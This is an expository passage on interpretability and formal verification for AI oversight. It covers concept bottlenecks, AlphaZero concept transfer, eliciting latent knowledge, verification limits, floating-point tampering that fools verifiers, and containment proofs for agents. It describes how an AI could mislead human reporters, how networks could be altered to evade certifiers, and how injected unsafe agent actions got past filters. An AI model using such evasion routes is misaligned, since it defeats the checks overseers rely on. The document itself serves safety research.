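Suppose positive and negative sentiment have a similarity of $-0.5$, and an unnamed direction for emotional intensity has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to them. The three conflict because the product of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.24, which is positive, while the similarity between positive and negative sentiment is negative. The frustration for a pair of known concepts is the size of the largest such product over all the SAE's directions.

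Ordinary similarity gives equal weight to parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a second classifier without a bottleneck and use it to weight the directions:

$$\bar F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,gg^\top, \qquad S_{rj} = \frac{q_r^\top \bar F d_j}{\sqrt{q_r^\top \bar F q_r}\,\sqrt{d_j^\top \bar F d_j}}$$

Here $p$ is the second classifier's probability of "yes", $g$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the activation, $q_r$ is the direction of the known concept and $d_j$ is the SAE's direction. The average covers cases near the classifier's decision boundary, so directions count for more when they affect its borderline decisions.

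Parisini and colleagues simulated the navigator's problem 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. The weighted measure was higher on the round Earth ($p = 0.0054$), but the unweighted measure did not differ significantly between the two ($p = 0.118$). They also generated 600 artificial datasets in which the missing concepts reinforced the relations among the known ones, opposed those relations or were independent of them. Bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concepts opposed the relations than when they reinforced them. The unrestricted classifier showed no significant difference between these two cases, so the tasks with opposing concepts were probably not harder in themselves.

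A formula for the best possible accuracy in their artificial setting shows why this happens:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

$T_1$ is the useful signal in the known concepts, $T_3$ is the part of the missing concepts' signal that the known ones reveal, and $T_4$ is the part they don't. Random noise contributes $\sigma^2$. $T_2$ is positive if the known and missing signals reinforce each other and negative if they oppose each other. With $T_1 = 4$, $T_3 = 1$ and a denominator of 1, the best accuracy is 88.5% when $T_2 = 1$ and 83.3% when $T_2 = -1$.

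The formula also shows that the test can fail to detect a missing concept that is independent of the known ones. In that case, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are both zero. The concept can still matter a great deal to the task through $T_4$, but it doesn't make the known concepts contradict each other.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in a set of 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was intensity. The second task was to tell gulls from terns. The known concepts were white upperparts and gull-like shape, and the missing one was solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing one to the model's vocabulary ($p = 0.0488$).

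This is weak evidence. The comparison used ten pairs of results from overlapping training data, and 0.0488 is the highest p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 that the test can produce with ten pairs. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance and chose sets of three whose correlations conflicted. The experiments suggest that the measure responds to a known omission, but they don't show that it can find a concept nobody has thought of. If it did find one, someone would still have to work out what the direction it identified in the activations meant.

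### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess system from Google DeepMind, offers a better test of whether people can learn concepts they don't already have. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people did not share.

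AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it chooses a move. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along a worse one, $z_t^-$. They then looked for a sparse vector $v$ that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at each step $t$. Such a vector might represent an idea behind the preferred plan, and finding it requires no human label.

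The researchers filtered these candidates twice. They first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had to understand chess but agree with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

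Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

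Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because the sample was small. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for surprising moves in general, or from easier puzzles in the final round. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would help separate these effects from learning the concepts. Still, the result is decent evidence that experts can learn to apply a machine concept before anyone has a good word for it. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, and for some concepts they found it hard to say what the puzzles had in common.

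The study cannot show how common alien concepts are, because the researchers deliberately selected concepts that an AI student could learn. The 97.6% of candidates they removed were not necessarily alien, since many may have been too familiar or too specific to a single position. People had also studied chess for centuries, the learners were among the best players in the world, and chess puzzles have answers that can be checked. There may be no equivalent test for a concept that a language model uses to choose between courses of action.

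### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in a position paper in early 2025 that people need new words to understand AI, both for machine concepts they should learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector, using examples of the concept it should stand for. People can then use the word in prompts to control the model's answers.

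The method worked for concepts such as flattery, short or long answers, and incorrect answers. The researchers could also ask the model what a new word meant. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the model gave the definition "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect.

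However, some definitions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model in similar ways. An English definition can therefore work well as an instruction to a model but mislead people about what the term means. This is a problem for any certificate that relies on a model's own explanation of a term.

People chose most of the concepts in these experiments, so the results mainly show that a new word can carry a known concept into a model. Researchers could name an unknown concept by collecting examples in which an unexplained direction is active and training a new word on them. The word would at least give people a stable way to refer to the direction.

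Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation in this way from interpreting it. Identification is sometimes enough for a certificate. Suppose a direction that nobody can interpret reliably becomes active before an agent deletes files without permission. Operators could set a rule that stops the agent whenever the direction's activation passes a certain level. This would add a term to the certifying language without adding a human concept. But because the operators would not understand the direction, they would need separate evidence that the rule still worked in new situations.

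### Translating what a model knows

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, posed a related problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of a camera. The system's internal state could represent the theft even though people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

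Suppose developers train a second component, a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that translates the internal state correctly would do perfectly on these cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two would give different answers only when the video fools people, and the developers have no correct labels for those cases. More data of the same kind wouldn't help the developers tell the two apart.

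The translation may also be complicated because the system might have no internal variable for "diamond" and instead track materials, forces or something less familiar. The developers would then need a map from the system's ontology, its way of dividing up the world, to their own. Unlike the search for alien concepts, this problem starts with a question people understand. A good translator could answer that question and still leave out any alien concept that influenced the system's plan.

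### Do different minds find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, is a reason for optimism about translation. According to the hypothesis, the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts. AlphaZero discovered human chess concepts independently, which is evidence for the hypothesis, at least in a game with fixed rules.

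*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee translation between two agents. The agents make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain their observations with different hidden variables, or latents. A natural latent $\Lambda$ for two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, meets two conditions:

- Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
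- Either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

For example, suppose you toss a bent coin thousands of times. The coin's bias accounts for everything that the first half of the tosses reveals about the second, and you can estimate the bias closely from either half. But you can't learn the result of the seventeenth toss from the second half.

The guarantee has a simple explanation in the exact case. Suppose another agent uses a different latent, $\Gamma$, that also accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal about each other, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Gamma$ is known. $\Lambda$ can be computed from either variable, always with the same result. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so $\Gamma$ must determine $\Lambda$. The first agent's concept is therefore a function of the second's.

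*Natural Latents* also shows that these conditions are necessary for a guarantee, so the main uncertainty is whether the concepts that matter for safety satisfy them. The diamond example is discouraging, because after a well-disguised theft nobody can tell from the video alone whether the diamond is there. Its presence therefore fails the second condition whenever the video is one of the two parts. It might satisfy the condition for other parts of the world, such as the weight on the diamond's stand and the light it reflects, but then people need access to that evidence.

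The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but a more capable system may predict things that people can't. It guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which word refers to which latent. Agreement among AI systems doesn't show that people can understand them either, since two models could converge on a concept that people lack, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

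### Linear translation

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use translation to interpret human feedback. They describe a person's ontology as a list of features, such as "the robot grasped the ball", each present to some degree in an episode $\xi$. The person values the episode by adding up these degrees, $\lambda_H(\xi)$, weighted by how much they like each feature, $R$. Suppose a matrix $T$ translates a model's features, $\lambda_M(\xi)$, into the person's. Then

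$$\lambda_H(\xi) = T\lambda_M(\xi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_H(\xi) \cdot R = \lambda_M(\xi) \cdot T^\top R.$$

Anything the person values can therefore also be written as a weighted sum of the model's features. Nobody has a complete list of human concepts, but Lang and Forré show that the developers don't need one if a suitable linear translation exists and the feedback covers enough cases.

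The translation must also match what people believe when they give feedback, even when they are wrong. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video sometimes rewarded a robot hand that was in front of a ball because they thought it was holding the ball. If developers know the viewers believed this, they can credit the reward to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position. The reporter that predicts what a viewer would say would be useful here, although it fails when the aim is to learn about the diamond.

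A linear translation may not exist. Suppose a model has one feature for whether the robot's fingers are closed and another for whether the ball is between them, each 0 or 1. The robot is grasping the ball only when both are 1. No weighted sum of the two features, even with a constant added, equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear translation works only if the model also has a feature for the combination. SAEs give some reason for hope, since they use linear maps to find many features that people can interpret. But Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, with only a preliminary proposal for trying it on large models.

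Even a correct translation of this kind could leave an alien concept hidden, because it gives zero weight to any feature of the model that contributes to nothing people recognise. This is harmless when the aim is to infer what people want. But the feature might still influence what the model does next, and an auditor who saw only the translated features would miss it.

### The ontological wall

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) doubt that looking inside a model reveals the model's own concepts. They take the term "ontological wall" from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who uses it for the limits set by an investigator's way of dividing a situation into objects and properties. Researchers may impose categories on a model and then mistake them for discoveries. In Anthropic's attribution graphs, for example, researchers group features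 by hand under labels such as "capital", so they supply some of the order in the graphs themselves.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that every method involves assumptions. The AlphaZero study, for example, avoided human labels but assumed that each concept was a single vector.

Researchers can still sometimes tell an imposed category from a real one. Tests on networks with random weights can expose structure that comes from the interpretation method, as they did for Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. If a label correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter the activations on new inputs, it probably corresponds to something the model uses, though perhaps not exactly to the human concept. The ontological wall is a good reason to require such checks, but it doesn't show that every interpretation fails them.

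Pafla and colleagues also object that people understand a system by using it, so even an accurate account of its internals may not help them. They compare a chatbot with a clinic's scoring rule for deciding which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised blood marker 1, and being over 65 0.5, while a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points qualify. If a patient has 1.5 points and a blood test then shows a raised marker, staff can see that the score rises to 2.5 and why the decision changes. The chatbot can list similar reasons, but staff can't rely on them to predict how a new test result would affect its decision.

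This is a reasonable standard for clinic staff, who need to predict and challenge individual decisions. An auditor looking for a hidden state has a different task, and Pafla and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals can help experts with auditing and debugging. The clinic's rule is also much easier to vouch for than a concept bottleneck model, because it uses only four yes-or-no entries, which have no room for leaked information.

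## Which properties of a network can a formal proof state?

A person can verify the clinic's scoring rule by checking all 16 combinations of its four entries. A neural network has far too many possible inputs to check them all, and tests cover only the ones somebody tried. A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but someone first has to write the property in a language the proof method can handle.

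Most verification problems have the same form. Given a network $f$, a set $D$ of inputs and a set $P$ of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

$$\text{for all } x \in D, \quad f(x) \in P.$$

In the most studied case, $D$ contains every image within a small distance of a given image, and $P$ contains the outputs that assign that image's label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every claim it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true claim as true. A verifier may also answer "unknown", and one that always did so would be sound but would prove nothing.

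### A true claim that intervals can't prove

ReLU, a common function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which always hold the same number. Its output is therefore always 0, so the specification $|f(x)| \le 0.5$ is true.

Interval analysis, the simplest proof method, passes a lower and an upper bound through the network:

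- The input $x$ is in $[-1, 1]$.
- Each hidden unit is therefore in $[0, 1]$.
- The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $1 - 0 = 1$.

The result, $[-1, 1]$, is sound because it contains the true output, but it is too wide to prove the specification. An output of 1 would require $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ for the same input, which is impossible. Interval analysis can't rule this out because its language contains only statements of the form $a \le h_i \le b$, which bound one unit at a time and cannot express $h_1 = h_2$. The conjunctions in the three-bit example could not express "$a = b$" for the same reason.

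One remedy is to split the input range into pieces. On $[-1, 0]$ both units are 0, and on $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ the analysis gives an output in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so three pieces are enough to prove the specification. But no finite number of pieces would prove that the output is exactly 0, because a piece of width $w$ on the positive side always gives $[-w, w]$. Splitting also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since halving each range in a network with 100 inputs produces $2^{100}$ pieces.

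The other remedy is a relational language, which can state how quantities depend on one another. Between $-1$ and $1$, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so for each unit

$$\max(0, x) \le h_i \le \frac{x + 1}{2}.$$

Both units have the same $x$, so they can differ by at most the gap between these bounds. The gap is widest at $x = 0$, where it is 0.5. This proves $|f(x)| \le 0.5$ but not $|f(x)| \le 0.4$. A language that relates the two units directly can state $h_1 = h_2$, and the analysis then gives $f(x) = 0$.

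*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) compares three common languages by describing the same set of inputs in each. Intervals give a square of area 4. Zonotopes, which write each variable as a sum of shared error terms, give a shape of area 3. Polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality, give a quadrilateral of area 2. A tighter shape includes fewer impossible inputs but takes more computation. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), tools keep zonotopes fast by occasionally dropping some error terms, and can recover some relations by analysing several units of a layer together.

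More precise languages of this kind have limits too. The larger of two numbers is easy to compute with one ReLU:

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1, so is the answer, but interval analysis gives $[0, 2]$ and the straight-line bound above gives $[0, 1.5]$. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for this function allows a precise analysis if the method bounds each unit separately with a convex shape (one without dents or holes). *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the limit to methods that bound several units together. Adding suitable units to the network or splitting the inputs into convex pieces makes these methods complete.

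*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that interval analysis loses precision when a network gives the same output for different inputs, as any useful classifier does.

### From metres to network inputs

People usually care about properties of the world, such as whether a car stays on the road, while a network verifier works with the network's numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) work through a small example in *Vehicle*. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. At each step, a neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

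Let $s$ be the current reading, $s'$ the previous one and $c$ the network's output. The proof requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

$$|c + 2s - s'| < 1.25.$$

This is enough because of how the car moves. If $e$ and $e'$ are the two sensor errors, the car's next position is

$$(c + 2s - s') - (2e - e') + \text{change in wind}.$$

The first part is less than 1.25 in size, the second is at most 0.75 and the third is at most 1. The car therefore stays less than 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road.

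However, the network doesn't take inputs in metres. Engineers scale the range from $-4$ to $4$ metres to the range from 0 to 1, because networks learn better that way. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the scaled current and previous readings, both must be between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition becomes

$$2.75 < c + 16x_0 - 8x_1 < 5.25.$$

A road engineer could check the version in metres but would probably not notice a mistake in this one.

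The full proof has three parts:

- Any controller that meets the condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
- Any network that meets the scaled condition also meets the condition in metres.
- This particular network meets the scaled condition.

Interactive theorem provers, which check proofs that a person guides, are good at the argument about the road. Network verifiers are good at checking the network, and some have handled networks with millions of neurons, compared with a few hundred in an interactive prover alone. Neither tool is suited to converting between metres and scaled inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this the "embedding gap". Their tool, Vehicle, lets someone write the condition once, in metres, and translates it into the forms that the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover use.

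Vehicle makes specifications easier to read, but it doesn't let its verifier, Marabou, prove new kinds of property. Marabou searches for values that satisfy a list of linear constraints. It can prove that every input gives a safe output by finding no input that gives an unsafe one. It can't handle a condition on the product of two variables, or a claim such as "for every position of the car, some steering command avoids the obstacle", which combines "for every" with "some". Vehicle rejects such specifications and reports which part caused the problem.

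For images and language, the harder problem is writing the specification at all. A simple formula can scale metres, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Daggitt and colleagues therefore say that their method doesn't easily apply to computer vision or natural language. Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. Such a proof can be valuable, but it covers only consistency. If the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, the proof may show that it gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered version of the image.

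### Proofs about an agent's actions

With language models, developers can avoid some of these difficulties by proving properties of the software around the model. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes semantic verification, such as proving that a diagnosis is correct, from computational verification, such as proving that a system added up its evidence scores correctly. Semantic verification would need a formal description of the world, and Koomullil doesn't attempt it. The computational proofs list some judgements from AI models as assumptions, such as whether a document supports a claim.

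Even a correct proof of this kind protects only against what its conditions cover. In one of Koomullil's tests, the researcher injected unsafe actions while an agent worked with files. A proof-checked filter blocked 67% of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The rest got past the proof-checked filter because its formal conditions were incomplete, though its records showed which conditions needed extending.

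Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, make no assumptions about the model's judgement. Their proof treats the model as a black box that may return any action of a permitted type at any time. They applied this approach to PocketFlow, a small framework that connects a language model to files and tools, and proved that it enforces three rules: the agent can read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

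The proof uses a simplified description of the framework. It first shows that the simplified version obeys the rules whatever action arrives, and then that every step of the detailed version matches a permitted step of the simplified one. By induction, no sequence of actions can break the rules. The result doesn't depend on the model's internal state, so it holds whether the model is careless or scheming. In terms of the sufficiency condition, the requested action and the framework's own records are enough to determine whether a rule has been broken.

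That independence limits what the proof can state to the type of action, its arguments, the recorded events and the state of the framework. Moon and Varshney deliberately exclude truthfulness and deception, because these depend on what the model's words mean. Suppose an agent may email reports to its manager. A proof could establish that it emails nobody else, or that no report contains a string in the format of an account number. But a false report can satisfy every rule of this kind, just as an accurate one can.

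The guarantee also assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the verified framework. If the agent can run its own Python code or exploit a flaw in the operating system, the proof doesn't apply, so Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox as well. The proof also guarantees little when a permitted action is very general. For example, proving that an agent only runs shell commands is nearly useless if it may run any command it likes.

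A specification can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write much of the formal specification from a template. When they tried this on an agent whose actions had no matching field in the template, one version of their method left the relevant field blank. The safety rule then applied to a list that was always empty, so it was trivially true. The proof checker accepted it, and so did three additional checks meant to catch weak specifications. Moon and Varshney propose another check to confirm that each rule applies to something that can happen.

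### The numbers in the deployed network

Most network verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 64-bit format, $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Computing $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware, the software or the number of inputs they process together.

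Floating-point rounding errors can invalidate proofs about a network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reported cases in which two verifiers gave false guarantees. Many later verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues point out that their guarantees still cover only the network computed in exact arithmetic, not the one that runs. They tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on digit classifiers deliberately altered to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One altered network was right 98.11% of the time at one precision and 0.11% at another. Every configuration missed the altered behaviour in at least two of the networks.

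For one of those two, the verifiers missed altered behaviour that was possible in principle but didn't appear in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. The precision failure is more worrying because people routinely change the precision when they deploy a network. Interval analysis is sound for the deployed network if it follows exactly the same precision and order of operations, but this is difficult if the order changes from run to run.

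Without deliberate tampering, the problem seems much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a fast method that certifies an image when

$$m > L\varepsilon.$$

Here $m$ is the margin between the top label's score and a rival's, $L$ is a limit on how fast that margin can change as the input changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the input that the certificate must cover. Murray searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found them only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. He found none at the usual distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

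When an adversary controlled the weights, false certificates appeared at the usual distances too. Murray refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits, 204 (2.5%) for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) for small colour photographs. The true counts may be higher because the search could miss false certificates. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, and the exact-arithmetic certifier could not distinguish them.

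Murray then developed a certifier that is sound for floating-point execution under standard rounding rules. It increases the required margin by enough to cover the worst possible rounding error. It rejected every false certificate he had found and still certified most images in a few milliseconds each, though the colour photographs took longer. He checked the theory in a theorem prover, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The method also covers only a kind of network much simpler than a transformer.

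General software verifiers can instead check the network's actual code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. With no added models of the mathematical library, ESBMC solved 162 tasks and made no mistakes, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 and wrongly reported a violation in 121 others. Only PeSCo wrongly declared properties true, in 10 cases. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages that connect specifications, proofs and running code.

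### A property that first-order logic can't express

Some languages lack a property however much computing power is available. A standard example is that first-order logic, the usual logic of "for all" and "there exists", can't express that a set has an even number of elements. Here the logic can refer to elements of the set and state whether two of them are equal, but it has no other vocabulary. It can state that a set has at least two elements:

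$$\exists x\, \exists y\; (x \neq y).$$

This sentence has quantifier depth 2, because one "there exists" is inside another. It distinguishes a set of one element from a set of two, which no sentence of depth 1 can do. In general, every sentence of depth $k$ has the same truth value in a set $A$ with $k$ elements as in a set $B$ with $k + 1$ elements.

The proof matches elements of $A$ with elements of $B$, one pair at a time. Suppose a sentence begins "there exists an $x$", and some element of $A$ makes the rest true. If that element already has a partner in $B$, the partner is the choice for $x$ in $B$. Otherwise, any unmatched element of $B$ will do. An unmatched element is always available, because a sentence of depth $k$ requires at most $k$ choices and both sets have at least $k$ elements. The same argument works from $B$ to $A$, and it also covers "for all", which means that no exception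 exists. After at most $k$ choices, only statements about whether the chosen elements are equal remain. These have the same truth value in both sets, because two chosen elements of $A$ are equal exactly when their partners in $B$ are equal.

Now suppose some sentence were true of exactly the finite sets with an even number of elements. It would have some depth $k$, so it would be true of both a set with $k$ elements and a set with $k + 1$ elements, or of neither. But exactly one of $k$ and $k + 1$ is even, so there is no such sentence.

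First-order logic can't define evenness for finite sets of every size, even though evenness is easy to check. If the set has at most 100 elements, a long sentence can list every even size up to 100. For larger finite sets, someone can supply a pairing of the elements as evidence. First-order logic can state that the pairing is mutual and gives every element exactly one partner other than itself, which is possible only if the set's size is even. A certificate can therefore sometimes establish a property that its language can't define, if it comes with the right evidence.

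Reachability is a more practical example. First-order logic can't express it over finite networks of connections either. It can express "Agent A can pass a message to the payment system in at most three steps" but not "in any number of steps". Someone who wants to certify that no chain of delegation leads from an untrusted agent to the payment system needs a stronger logic, a limit on the length of the chain, or evidence such as a list of agents that includes the untrusted one, leaves out the payment system and has no connections to anything outside the list.

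### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that if some programs have a given behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. "Behaviour" here means what the program computes, not how its code is written.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this for all programs. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never deletes the database". To find out whether a program $M$ stops, they could write a new program that runs $M$ harmlessly and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database exactly when $M$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

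The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", or a proof about one particular program. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to verify. Two preprints from 2026 draw stronger conclusions for AI safety than their proofs support.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as a string $x$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$, so a random-looking string has high complexity. Hasan proves that for large enough $n$, a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form

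$$P(x) \text{ and } K(x) > n,$$

where $P(x)$ means that the output complies with the policy. This is correct, and it follows from a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find this one and print the $x$ it mentions. That short program would then produce $x$, so $x$ would not be complex after all.

Hasan concludes that no formal verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove that a case is compliant, not that it is complex. Suppose the policy is that a binary string must start with 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of them have very high complexity. Yet checking the first digit is enough to prove that a string complies. The same is true of any policy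 that a program can check case by case, since a record of the check serves as the proof.

Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. The paper's argument doesn't support this recommendation, though it may still be good practice. In the paper, verifying a case already means finding a proof for that case, so if some compliant cases had no proof, systems would have nothing to attach to those outputs.

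*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with other classic results, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can reliably certify a general AI system over all possible finite hardware. But a developer needs a guarantee for the hardware in use, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking any one fixed finite structure is decidable. He also states that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, although Peano arithmetic is normally a first-order theory.

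The preprint's main new claim is about systems that modify themselves. The preprint proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. It then claims that this is impossible even for programs already known to be safe, but its own example refutes this. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification makes it answer only for the input 0. The modified program is never safe, so for any program known to be safe, an algorithm can correctly answer that the modification will not preserve its safety.

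Another of its theorems states that a system can always evade a verifier that doesn't reject correct behaviour. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on every input the verifier examines and badly on the rest. This argument applies to verifiers that only sample behaviour, as testing does, but not to verifiers that read the program. For example, the relational analysis of $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ proved a claim about infinitely many inputs by examining two hidden units, without running the network on any input.

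### Fixed networks and tailored proofs

For a fixed ReLU network, an algorithm can in principle determine whether any specification made of linear inequalities holds. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0. For any given pattern of which units do which, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the specification. A network with 300 ReLUs has at most $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so checking them all would eventually end, but no computer could check that many.

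Faster methods skip most of the patterns, but they can't avoid the difficulty entirely. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Many real networks are easier to verify than the worst case.

Language models use other functions besides ReLU, but the digital version of a model with a fixed context window has finitely many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about $10^{4699}$. Whether the model meets a specification for a single reply is therefore decidable in principle, provided a program can check the reply. Undecidability becomes more relevant when an agent writes and runs programs, because a question about the agent may then depend on whether an arbitrary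 program stops. Containment proofs avoid this problem by establishing limits on what any program can do to the outside world, without predicting what it will compute.

Developers can also design a system so that the property they care about is easy to prove, or build the proof from an understanding of the network's mechanism. The undecidability results do not prevent this, because they concern methods that must work for every program. Such a proof applies only to the system it was written for. Vehicle therefore stores a digital fingerprint of the verified network file. If someone retrains the car's controller, the proof that the car stays on the road is rejected until they verify the new network.

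## Can behaviour be certified without understanding every internal state?

The proof that the car stays on the road covers every input its controller could receive within the stated range, and nobody had to work out what the controller's internal numbers meant. Containment proofs don't depend on a model's internals, but they only limit which actions an agent can take. Researchers who want to certify what a large model does within those limits usually understand only part of its internal state. They can still make progress by bounding how much the remaining part could change the output, or by detecting when that part is doing something unusual.

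### Bounding the effect of the remainder

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation $h$ as $\hat h$ and leaves out a remainder, which may contain rare features, dense components and fitting errors. Let $g(h)$ be the margin by which the later layers favour refusing a dangerous request over complying with it. If $g$ changes by at most $L$ times any change in its input, then

$$|g(h) - g(\hat h)| \le L\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert.$$

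Suppose researchers have shown that the margin is at least 1 when the model runs on the reconstruction, and that $L = 3$. A remainder of length 0.2 can then change the margin by at most 0.6, so the model still refuses, whatever the remainder represents.

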